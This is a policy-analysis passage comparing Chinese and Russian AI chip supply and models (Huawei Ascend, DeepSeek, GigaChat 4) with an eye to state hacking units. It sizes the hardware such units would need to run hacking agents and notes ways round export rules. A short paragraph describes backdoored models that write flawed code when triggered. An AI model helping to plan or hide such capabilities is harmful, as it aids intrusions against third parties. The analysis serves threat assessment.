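Most of the growth since then has come from Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer study by Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 5.9 million chips. Huawei's new flagship, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, with about a seventh of the performance per chip, so their total computing power would be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

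Epoch AI's full report breaks down Huawei's production, so readers can check the conversion to H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, a ratio of 0.51. The older 910C has a ratio of 0.76.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
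| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | Fast, Chinese |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Fast, smuggled |

These add up to 867,000, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia's output comes to 23 million.

Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT reads 4 TB per second, the 910C about 3.2 and the 950PR 1.6, while an H100 reads 3.35. Huawei's 2026 output has the combined bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. This makes its chips better suited to running models than the headline comparison suggests, although Nvidia's output is still nearly 20 times larger.

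*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar estimate with more generous assumptions about production. According to a summary by the research firm TrendForce, even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, they would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and four million in 2027 would provide 2%.

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Two shortages limit Huawei, one of advanced manufacturing and one of fast memory. American export controls contribute to both.

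SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the pattern of a chip onto silicon. It uses older machines and prints the pattern in several passes, which is slower and more likely to go wrong. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, is using for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to build its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

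A chip designer can make up for lower density with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. Die size also helps explain why Huawei made the 950 weaker than the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect rate, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working ones from each wafer.

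Memory is the tighter limit for now. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls ended those purchases at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Because HBM is scarce, Huawei split the 950 into two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of inference, processing the user's input, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Huawei saves the HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

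Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures for smuggled memory are guesswork. It inferred them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

More Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia this decade. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's computing output in 2026 at nearly 200 times Huawei's, counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should rise to nine times as its chips improve, leaving it about 100 times ahead overall. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only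 about 11% of Nvidia's output.

**Software.** Engineers have had twenty years to learn Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. These views differ partly because they concern different tasks. DeepSeek has now shown that Ascend chips can run a large model for customers, but Chinese labs still do most of their training on Nvidia hardware.

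### First in China, far behind in the world

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. This is probably true, and it does not contradict Epoch AI. Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and the H200s it began to deliver afterwards brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. One per cent of Nvidia's expected output for the year would be 59,000 chips. Huawei can sell many times that number in China and still make only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia worldwide.

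China's shift to domestic AI chips was sudden. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million chips to China in 2025 and Huawei shipped 812,000. The article also cites a forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported a TrendForce forecast that all foreign suppliers together would keep 21% of China's AI server market, down from 34%. Beijing has encouraged the shift by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

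Xu also admitted that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for its Chinese customers. The Straits Times reported that the company had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, which it blamed on a shortage of components.

Huawei has moved up the release of its Ascend 960 chip. The company's first public plan, described in Caixin's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025), promised four new chips by 2028, with the Ascend 960 due at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release one version of the 960 in early 2027 and the other in the third quarter of that year, followed by the Ascend 970 in 2028.

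Somala and Bye estimate a planned sevenfold improvement over those two generations. Much of it comes from redesigning the chip for low-precision arithmetic, which suits quantized models. The 950 delivers 2 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, so the 970 would reach 14 if the sevenfold improvement applies there. Nvidia's B300 already delivers 13.5, so Huawei would still be years behind.

After that, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. It is trying this first in phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, far denser than anything SMIC can print in one layer. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

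### Horinger and DeepSeek's live traffic

The chips are already running in large data centres. One of the biggest is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate how much power the computers there can use, by counting the cooling units on the roofs and calculating how much heat these can remove. It then uses Huawei's sales at the time to infer which chips each building probably held. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation, such as moving fans and water vapour.

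Huawei's Horinger data centre is estimated to have about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two other sites in China seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

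That is small by American standards, but it is still a lot of computing power. At 40% of its rated speed, Horinger could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in about a day and a half. Ascend clusters may fall well short of 40%, and the calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a final run. China can still train good models despite its shortage of computing power, but the shortage limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run at once and how quickly they can follow American companies to bigger models.

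DeepSeek has provided the best evidence that Ascend chips work in daily use. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the average request over two hours of operation contained about 98,000 tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second.

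Those speeds depend heavily on caching. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), 97.2% of the input was text the system had already processed, as happens when an agent resends its whole history at every step. Each card took in about 930,000 tokens per second, but only 26,000 were new. A hacking agent works the same way, so it would benefit just as much. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend or how many chips it uses, and the figures cover inference, not training.

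Anyone with Ascend chips can now use DeepSeek's code, which spares a small team much of the work of making the model run well. The chips may be harder to get. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

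### The American rule on rented chips

Chinese companies make up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to close a way around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

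The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia matters most here because of the cluster in Johor.

The rule could eventually affect the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. How quickly it does so depends on what happens to chips already installed. Guidance from May 2026 had allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using their installed chips until further notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but it did not define "legitimate".

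If the loss of rented chips slows Chinese developers, their open-weight models would improve more slowly, which would indirectly affect operators who depend on them. The rule's direct effect on hacking units is probably small. A unit that rents a single server through a front company is buying little computing power by the standards of an AI lab, and the data centre may not know who the customer is.

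### What a hacking unit needs

Eight Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB of memory each together have 768 GB and can read 32,000 GB per second. Both figures are slightly higher than those of the H100 server that could run 300 agents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,700 GB at four bits, so a unit would need 18 of these chips to run it.

To run 30,000 agents at once, far more than any known operation has, a Chinese intelligence service would need about 100 such servers. These would hold 800 chips, or 0.25% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The service could also use the older H20s that Nvidia sold legally, which would fill nearly 190,000 eight-chip servers. The United States cannot switch those chips off.

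Fine-tuning would not strain the supply either, as it can usually run on the same machines. Even training a new model like V4.1-Flash from scratch would take 2,000 H100s for two months, about 0.1% of the capacity inside China, and a skilled team. Matching the largest American projects would take far more of that capacity. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than half the total ChinaTalk counted inside China.

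The Chinese government can therefore get a few hundred chips for its security services even when companies are waiting for deliveries, but it is much less clear whether it has done so. None of the estimates above separately counts chips held by the Chinese military or the Ministry of State Security, and satellite images of cooling units show how much power a building uses but not who its customers are. The state also has its own computing centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, but it is not public how much time on them, if any, goes to hacking units.

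American rules are meant to keep legally sold Nvidia chips away from state hackers. Under terms the US government set in January 2026, exporters must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely, and Chinese importers must screen their customers for links to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company would therefore have to turn away its own government, which can order it to cooperate with the intelligence services. Smugglers ignore the terms, which also do not cover Ascend chips. A contractor that hacks for the state could rent Ascend servers from a Chinese cloud company as an ordinary business customer.

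## Russia's models: GigaChat, YandexGPT and their Chinese foundations

Russian operators have a domestic alternative to China's open-weight models. On 26 November 2026 Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, published GigaChat 4, a 708-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. In Sber's own tests, it keeps up with recent Chinese models on short coding tasks but falls well behind on long ones. Some other Russian companies take the cheaper route of training Chinese models further in Russian.

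### What Russians can download

GigaChat is both an assistant for the Russian public and the family of models behind it. Sber has changed the flagship's size repeatedly. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had 702 billion parameters. Its successor, 3.5 Ultra, introduced on 6 July 2026, had 432 billion and was also released as open source, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026).

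GigaChat 4 is again a large model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that it sends each token through eight of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, so about 41 billion parameters are active at a time. The model has an MIT licence, as DeepSeek's models do. Sber also published the base version, a text predictor not yet trained to act as an assistant, and snapshots from partway through training.

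For the 8-bit version, the developers suggest two servers with eight H100s each, as the weights alone take 708 GB and one such server has 640 GB of memory. At four bits, the weights would take 354 GB, or about 425 GB with working memory, so one server would be enough. Compressed versions are already on Hugging Face, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026).

The smaller GigaChat 4 37B matters more to an operator without a server, because it just fits on a 24 GB gaming card. It has 37 billion parameters, about four billion of them active. At four bits, the weights take 18.5 GB, or about 22 GB with the usual allowance for overhead. The model could generate at most about 500 tokens per second on such a card. The licence limits free use to individuals with no commercial purpose, but this is unlikely to deter a hacking unit. *GigaChat 3.1 Lightning*, published on Sber's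 Hugging Face account, ai-sage, is smaller still, with ten billion parameters and 1.8 billion active.

Sber also runs GigaChat 4 as a service, through its assistant and two cloud catalogues listed in the ITWeb press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). Sber could see what customers type, but a Russian operator has less to fear from a Russian state bank than from OpenAI or a company in Beijing. A unit with no hardware of its own could use a large model without a foreign provider being able to monitor its use or cut off access.

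Yandex, Russia's main search company, makes the YandexGPT models and the assistant Alice. In 2025 it published YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small model with eight billion parameters, and offered the larger Pro version as a cloud service. YandexGPT 5 Lite cannot replace the Chinese flagship models.

### Borrowed designs and borrowed weights

A developer can build on another company's model in two ways. It can copy the architecture, the plan of calculations inside the model, from a published paper, then start with random weights and pay for the whole training run. Or it can start from the other company's trained weights, which already contain most of the new model's knowledge, and pay only for extra training. Claims that Russian AI is "really Chinese" fail to distinguish between the two.

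Sber has plainly borrowed from DeepSeek's designs. The files of an earlier small model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, include model code with DeepSeek's name on it. The model card for the July flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, describes a hybrid in which some layers use Multi-head Latent Attention, a DeepSeek technique that compresses the cache. The others use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. GigaChat 4 has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 that use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects the most relevant earlier passages and skips the rest. Sber's press release calls the architecture proprietary, which can be true only of the way it combines these techniques.

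The developers deny the second kind of borrowing. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the GigaChat team, describes models "created from scratch" with a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) designed for Russian. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, salute-developers' description accompanying the next generation's code, also rules out foreign base weights.

The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* instead describes both Sber's and Yandex's models as "reportedly" Chinese ones with additional training, and argues that Russian companies have too few chips to train large models from scratch. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima, makes a similar point about "some leading Russian models" without naming them.

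For Sber, the developers' account is more convincing. Weights work only in a network of the same shape, and GigaChat's flagships have 702, 432 and 708 billion parameters, which match none of the DeepSeek models on Sber's comparison tables. A developer can enlarge or prune a borrowed model, but this is harder if the developer also replaces the tokenizer and most of the attention layers. Outsiders can also examine the published snapshots for evidence of how the model learned.

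Training GigaChat 4 would take a large but plausible amount of computing. Sber aimed to train it on 20 trillion tokens of text, up from about 11 trillion. With 41 billion active parameters, that requires 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion), slightly more than DeepSeek needed for V4.1-Flash. Two thousand H100s would complete the training in about ten weeks. This does not rule out distillation, since a developer can start from random parameters and train on text that a Chinese model generated.

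The claim about Yandex may well be right, but The Russia Program does not say which Yandex models it means or which Chinese ones they came from.

T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff Bank, openly says that it built T-lite and T-Pro, released in late 2024, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen 3. The bank continued Qwen's original training on Russian web pages, books, code and its own data, then trained the model to follow instructions. It says this cost up to 90% less than training from scratch. A hacking unit that wanted a model with better Russian or specialist knowledge could do the same with any Chinese model whose weights it can download.

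### Strong on short tasks, weak on long ones

CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) quotes Sber's main selling point, that the model can work for hours inside a harness, the software that gives a model access to code, files and other tools. Hacking agents need the same ability. Antipov and Faisal have published relevant figures from Sber's technical report.

| Test | Subject | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
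|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks at a command line | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.4% | 74.3% |
| HLE | Hard academic questions | 23.9% | 43.4% |

The most important result here is on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek's odds of solving a task are about five times GigaChat's, although DeepSeek's model has fewer than half as many active parameters. Sber had an incentive to make its model look good, so this unflattering figure is probably accurate.

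GigaChat 4's lead on Terminal-Bench is less certain. Sber reported 71.7% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 77.8% for Mistral's Large 4, an odd order given that Chinese models beat Large 4 on most other measures. Sber's scores for its own older model also vary widely. The July model card lists GigaChat 3.5 Ultra at 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, while the November report lists it at 30.3% and 64.7%. The difference may arise because the card covers the version that answers instantly, and 3.5 also had a separate reasoning model. A change of set-up or mode thus moved the Terminal-Bench score by about 17 points, more than the ten that separate GigaChat 4 from DeepSeek.

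GigaChat 3.5's model card also suggests that Sber can train a good text predictor but has less success turning it into an agent. The base version averaged 71.9 on six coding tests, ahead of the base versions of DeepSeek V3.2 (65.6) and V4 Flash (67.1). The order reversed after the later stages of training, with the finished model trailing V3.2 by two points on SWE-bench Verified and scoring less than half as much on Terminal-Bench. Turning a text predictor into an agent relies on reinforcement learning, and the card presents one form of it, online reinforcement learning, as the main addition in 3.5. GigaChat 4's higher scores suggest that Sber has since made progress.

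The model card lists no hacking benchmark, so coding scores are used here as a rough substitute. Two days after GigaChat 4's release, Faisal wrote that no independent evaluator had tested it.

GigaChat 4 performs best in Russian. In Sber's own tests, it scored 86 for Russian-language dialogue, compared with 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the best of the foreign models tested. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported a year earlier that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models' answers, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

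Both can be right. LM Arena includes the closed American models that Sber left out of its comparison, and Sber has released at least two new flagships since. In Sber's July model card, GigaChat 3.5 scores 62.9 on a Russian arena test against GPT-5, up from 38.2 for GigaChat 3.1 and almost level with DeepSeek V3.2's 63.6. The 25th place is therefore out of date, but only Sber's own figures show by how much. The comparison with open-weight models is more relevant to an operator who has lost access to American services.

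### Half a year behind, or not in the race

Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about half a year. Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports that he attributes the gap to Chinese developers' greater computing power, which lets them try more designs and training methods at once. He considers Russian work equal in other respects. He also puts China about half a year behind the United States, for the same reason.

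The scores mostly support Gref's estimate. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 on the 15 tests listed on its model card, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, which was seven months older. GigaChat 4 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 80.6% seven months earlier, according to the blog skeptiklog (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GigaChat 4 roughly matched GLM-5.3, which came out three months earlier.

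These tests are public, and V4 Pro did much worse on the US government's private tests. DeepSWE results suggest a longer lag on extended work but do not show how long it is. Sber also left the strongest Chinese models out of its comparison; Faisal mentions Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Half a year is a fair estimate of the Russian lag behind Chinese models in ordinary coding, but it is probably too short for long agent tasks. If that estimate is right and Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, Russian models are 10 to 14 months behind the American frontier.

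Two months before Gref spoke, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) gave a much harsher assessment in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*. He blames Russia's institutions, citing weak property rights, courts that depend on the state, and elites that no competitor can displace. Research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. The most successful technology firms with Russian founders, such as the computing company Nebius, now operate abroad. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, above all the state sector. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) adds that Russia's AI software market was worth about $318 million in 2025.

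Kiselev asks whether Russia can produce a company like OpenAI, with customers around the world and the income to keep growing. He cites no model scores, and GigaChat 4 appeared four months after his article. The model does not refute him, because a state bank can pay for a respectable model without having global customers or that kind of income. For a hacking unit, a niche product for the state sector may be enough.

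Gref's explanation, a lack of computing power, leaves out the loss of skilled workers. Anna Fedosova, a founder who left Russia's technology sector for Prague, told the Wall Street Journal that 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers had gone. That is one emigrant's estimate, but Russian officials count at least 100,000 IT specialists who left in 2022 and did not return. More accelerators alone might therefore not close the gap.

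### The AI law and Chinese weights

President Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers models with at least a billion parameters, which includes even the smallest GigaChat. The law's two main categories are "sovereign" and "national" models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, both must run and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

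Sovereign and national models differ in how much foreign material they may contain. A Russian developer must control a sovereign model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it in full. A national model may contain foreign components under open licences, as long as the Russian developer keeps control of them. Stricter rules on which large models qualify take effect in March 2027.

A model like T-Pro would probably fail the sovereign test because T-Bank cannot repeat Alibaba's original training of Qwen, but it could still qualify as national. GigaChat has a better claim to be sovereign if Sber did train it from scratch, because Sber could then repeat the training, even with a design copied from a paper. Kimi K3 is a harder case because its custom licence might not count as open, though the March rules may settle that.

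So the law encourages Russian developers to use their own weights but does not forbid Chinese ones. It governs which products may carry an official label. As the Atlantic Council describes it, the law would not stop a government employee from downloading GLM-5.3 and running it on an isolated server.

Procurement rules may have more influence on what agencies use. State bodies generally have to buy from a register of Russian software when it contains a suitable product. For a decade the register placed no limits on open-source code from abroad, so a Russian company could qualify with a product built largely on foreign work. The government has been closing that gap, and in March 2026 it introduced separate criteria for AI software. Ministries that buy finished AI systems will increasingly get Russian ones, but procurement rules don't cover hacking units that download free model weights.

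### Whether an operator would choose GigaChat

State hackers have little reason to choose GigaChat 4 over Chinese models for hacking itself. Outside testers have found that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, and nobody has published comparable evidence for GigaChat 4. The Russian model is also more expensive to run than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its top speed on the same server is about 2.6 times lower because it has 41 billion active parameters instead of 16 billion. It also does worse on long tasks.

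GigaChat is more useful for working with Russian text. A unit might use it to sort stolen Russian-language documents or summarise them for its superiors. But its four-point lead on Sber's own test is small, and an operator could narrow it by training a Chinese model further on Russian, as T-Bank did.

Censorship makes the Russian models less useful for propaganda. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused outright to answer sensitive questions. A deputy minister wants filters on both questions and answers. These restrictions could inconvenience an operator who needs invented arguments from both sides of the war in Ukraine. The base version of GigaChat 4 avoids much of the problem, because developers normally wait until the later stages of training to teach a model to refuse.

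A Russian service could still choose GigaChat because it distrusts China. A developer can train a model to behave differently when given a particular input, for example by writing code with a hidden flaw. Outsiders would struggle to detect this behavior in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Sber can let Russian inspectors examine its training data and interview its staff, which any Chinese company is unlikely to do. The risk of hidden behavior matters most for systems that handle Russian secrets and less for an agent that probes foreign networks.

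GigaChat also gives Russia some protection if Beijing were to stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Russia would still have a developer, Sber, that can train a large model, provided it can get the accelerators. But the loss would hurt Sber too, because much of GigaChat's design comes from research that DeepSeek published.

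## Russia's accelerators and their supply

Sber has published a 708-billion-parameter model, but it will struggle to find enough chips to train much larger ones. Before the war in Ukraine, Yandex and Sber had about 4,500 A100s, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre chip. Sber has since bought about 9,000 more accelerators, according to one unconfirmed report. The two companies' combined stock is equivalent to about 4,000 H100s if the newer chips are all A100s, or about 10,000 if they are all H100s. Even the higher figure is less than 0.5% of China's capacity. Imports also seem to have fallen sharply since 2024. The shortage matters much less to a hacking unit, which can run a large model on one or two servers.

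### The supercomputers of 2021

Russian companies bought their largest known machines legally, before the invasion. In November 2021, the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, included seven Russian systems, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Yandex owned three of them and Sberbank two. Moscow State University and the mobile operator MTS each had one, much lower in the ranking.

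The fastest one, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100 accelerators in 199 nodes, or servers, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. That is exactly eight per node, the usual number. An article by bne IntelliNews wrongly gives 1,592 as the number of nodes, which would mean nearly 13,000 chips. The machine's speed also fits the smaller count. It reached 21.5 petaflops in the ranking's test, or 13.5 teraflops per chip, which is reasonable for an A100 with a peak of 19.5. With 13,000 chips, each would have averaged less than two teraflops.

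Yandex's other two machines are somewhat smaller. ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) lists 1,088 A100s, and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 A100s with half the memory. That gives Yandex 3,776 A100s in all.

Sberbank's Christofari Neo has more than 700 A100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo*. The original Christofari, from 2019, uses Nvidia's older V100 chips. Sberbank reported a test speed of 6.7 petaflops for it. A V100 can reach at most about 7.8 teraflops in the arithmetic used in the test, so the machine must have at least 860 V100s. It more likely has about 1,200, because supercomputers rarely get close to their peak speed.

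These machines have aged. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and 101st in June 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). A Kazakh government system three places below it is nearly as fast and uses H200s, and it would need only a few hundred of them to reach that speed. The ranking cannot show how much Russia has bought since the war began, because owners choose whether to submit their machines, and a company with smuggled chips has good reason not to.

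### What Russia has added since

The largest reported addition is around 9,000 GPUs, gathered by Sber since February 2022, according to a single anonymous source. Dobrynin (2025), in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, describes the source as an AI expert with close ties to Sber's AI team. Dobrynin's employer, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, could not confirm the number. The expert did not specify the type of chip, and the total computing power could vary severalfold depending on the type.

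GigaChat 4 provides indirect evidence of Sber's chip supply. Its final training run would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Christofari Neo, working at 40% of its rated speed, would need about 21 months to complete the run, and Sber has released several other large models in the meantime. Nine thousand A100s would finish it in about seven weeks. So if Sber trained GigaChat from scratch, as its developers say, it must have obtained or rented thousands of chips after 2021. This weakens The Russia Program's argument that Russian companies have too few chips to train a large model from scratch.

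Another estimate is hard to reconcile with the insider's. www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (March 2025) put the number of GPUs in all Russian data centres at about 10,000, without identifying who counted them. Sber's reported purchases and the two companies' A100s alone exceed that by about 3,500. The 10,000 may cover only data centres that rent out capacity, or the insider's 9,000 may include weaker cards.

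Universities have added small systems. HSE University's *HPC cluster* in Moscow has four H100s, 48 A100s and 116 V100s. It also has some H200s, and their test speed suggests there are about 16. HSE University says a second cluster, due by the end of 2026 and meant mainly for training language models, should reach more than 360 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic. About 27 Nvidia B300s or 180 Huawei Ascend 950s would be enough to reach that speed.

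Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports that Moscow State University's MSU-270 has around 100 of the "latest graphics accelerators", but that the university would not name their maker. The headline speed of 400 petaflops works out at about four petaflops per chip, which matches Nvidia's highest figure for the H100 in eight-bit arithmetic.

| Owner | Accelerators | Basis | Reliability |
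|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, 2021 | 3,776 A100s | Published specifications | High |
| Sber, Christofari Neo | More than 700 A100s | Sber's cloud subsidiary | High |
| Sber, Christofari | About 1,200 V100s | Estimate from test speed | Fair |
| Sber, bought since February 2022 | About 9,000, type unknown | Anonymous insider | Low, but the order of magnitude is plausible |
| HSE University | About 70 A100s or better, 116 V100s | University's page and test speed | High |
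| Moscow State University, MSU-270 | About 100, make undisclosed | University's announcement | Fair |
| All Russian data centres, March 2025 | About 10,000 | Press report, no method | Low |

None of these figures separately counts chips held by the Russian military or the security services.

### Falling imports

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan banned exports of advanced chips to Russia. A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried by To Vima, showed that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips important for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. It also showed that the share of these imports supplied by China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92% in 2024.

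If both comparisons start from the same year, the Chinese part of the trade also shrank, from 22% of the pre-war total to about 15% of it (0.92 × 16%). China became Russia's main supplier mostly because the others left. Customs data can miss servers that smugglers declare as something else. They also mix data-centre accelerators with much more ordinary parts, so the number of H100-class chips could have fallen by more or less than 84%.

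Newer figures suggest that the decline continued. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (November 2026) cites the firm Kodik, which says that parallel imports of GPU servers (those brought in through third parties without the maker's consent) fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six.

Kodik's starting figure is probably too high, or most of the servers counted are small. Two thousand servers with eight accelerators each would hold 16,000 chips, more than all of Russia was thought to have in March 2025, but a server with only one or two cards also counts as a GPU server. The direction of the change is easier to believe, because Russia gets most of its chips through China. Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators there in the first half of 2026, so Chinese middlemen have had fewer to resell.

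Dobrynin also says that Chinese and Indian companies worry the West will sanction them for supplying Russia, and that Kazakhstan, another source of these "grey" imports, cannot get chips quickly or in large quantities itself. He adds that Nvidia will not honour the warranty when a chip imported this way burns out. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Journal that the crucial problem was buying chips at scale, which implies that small purchases are still possible.

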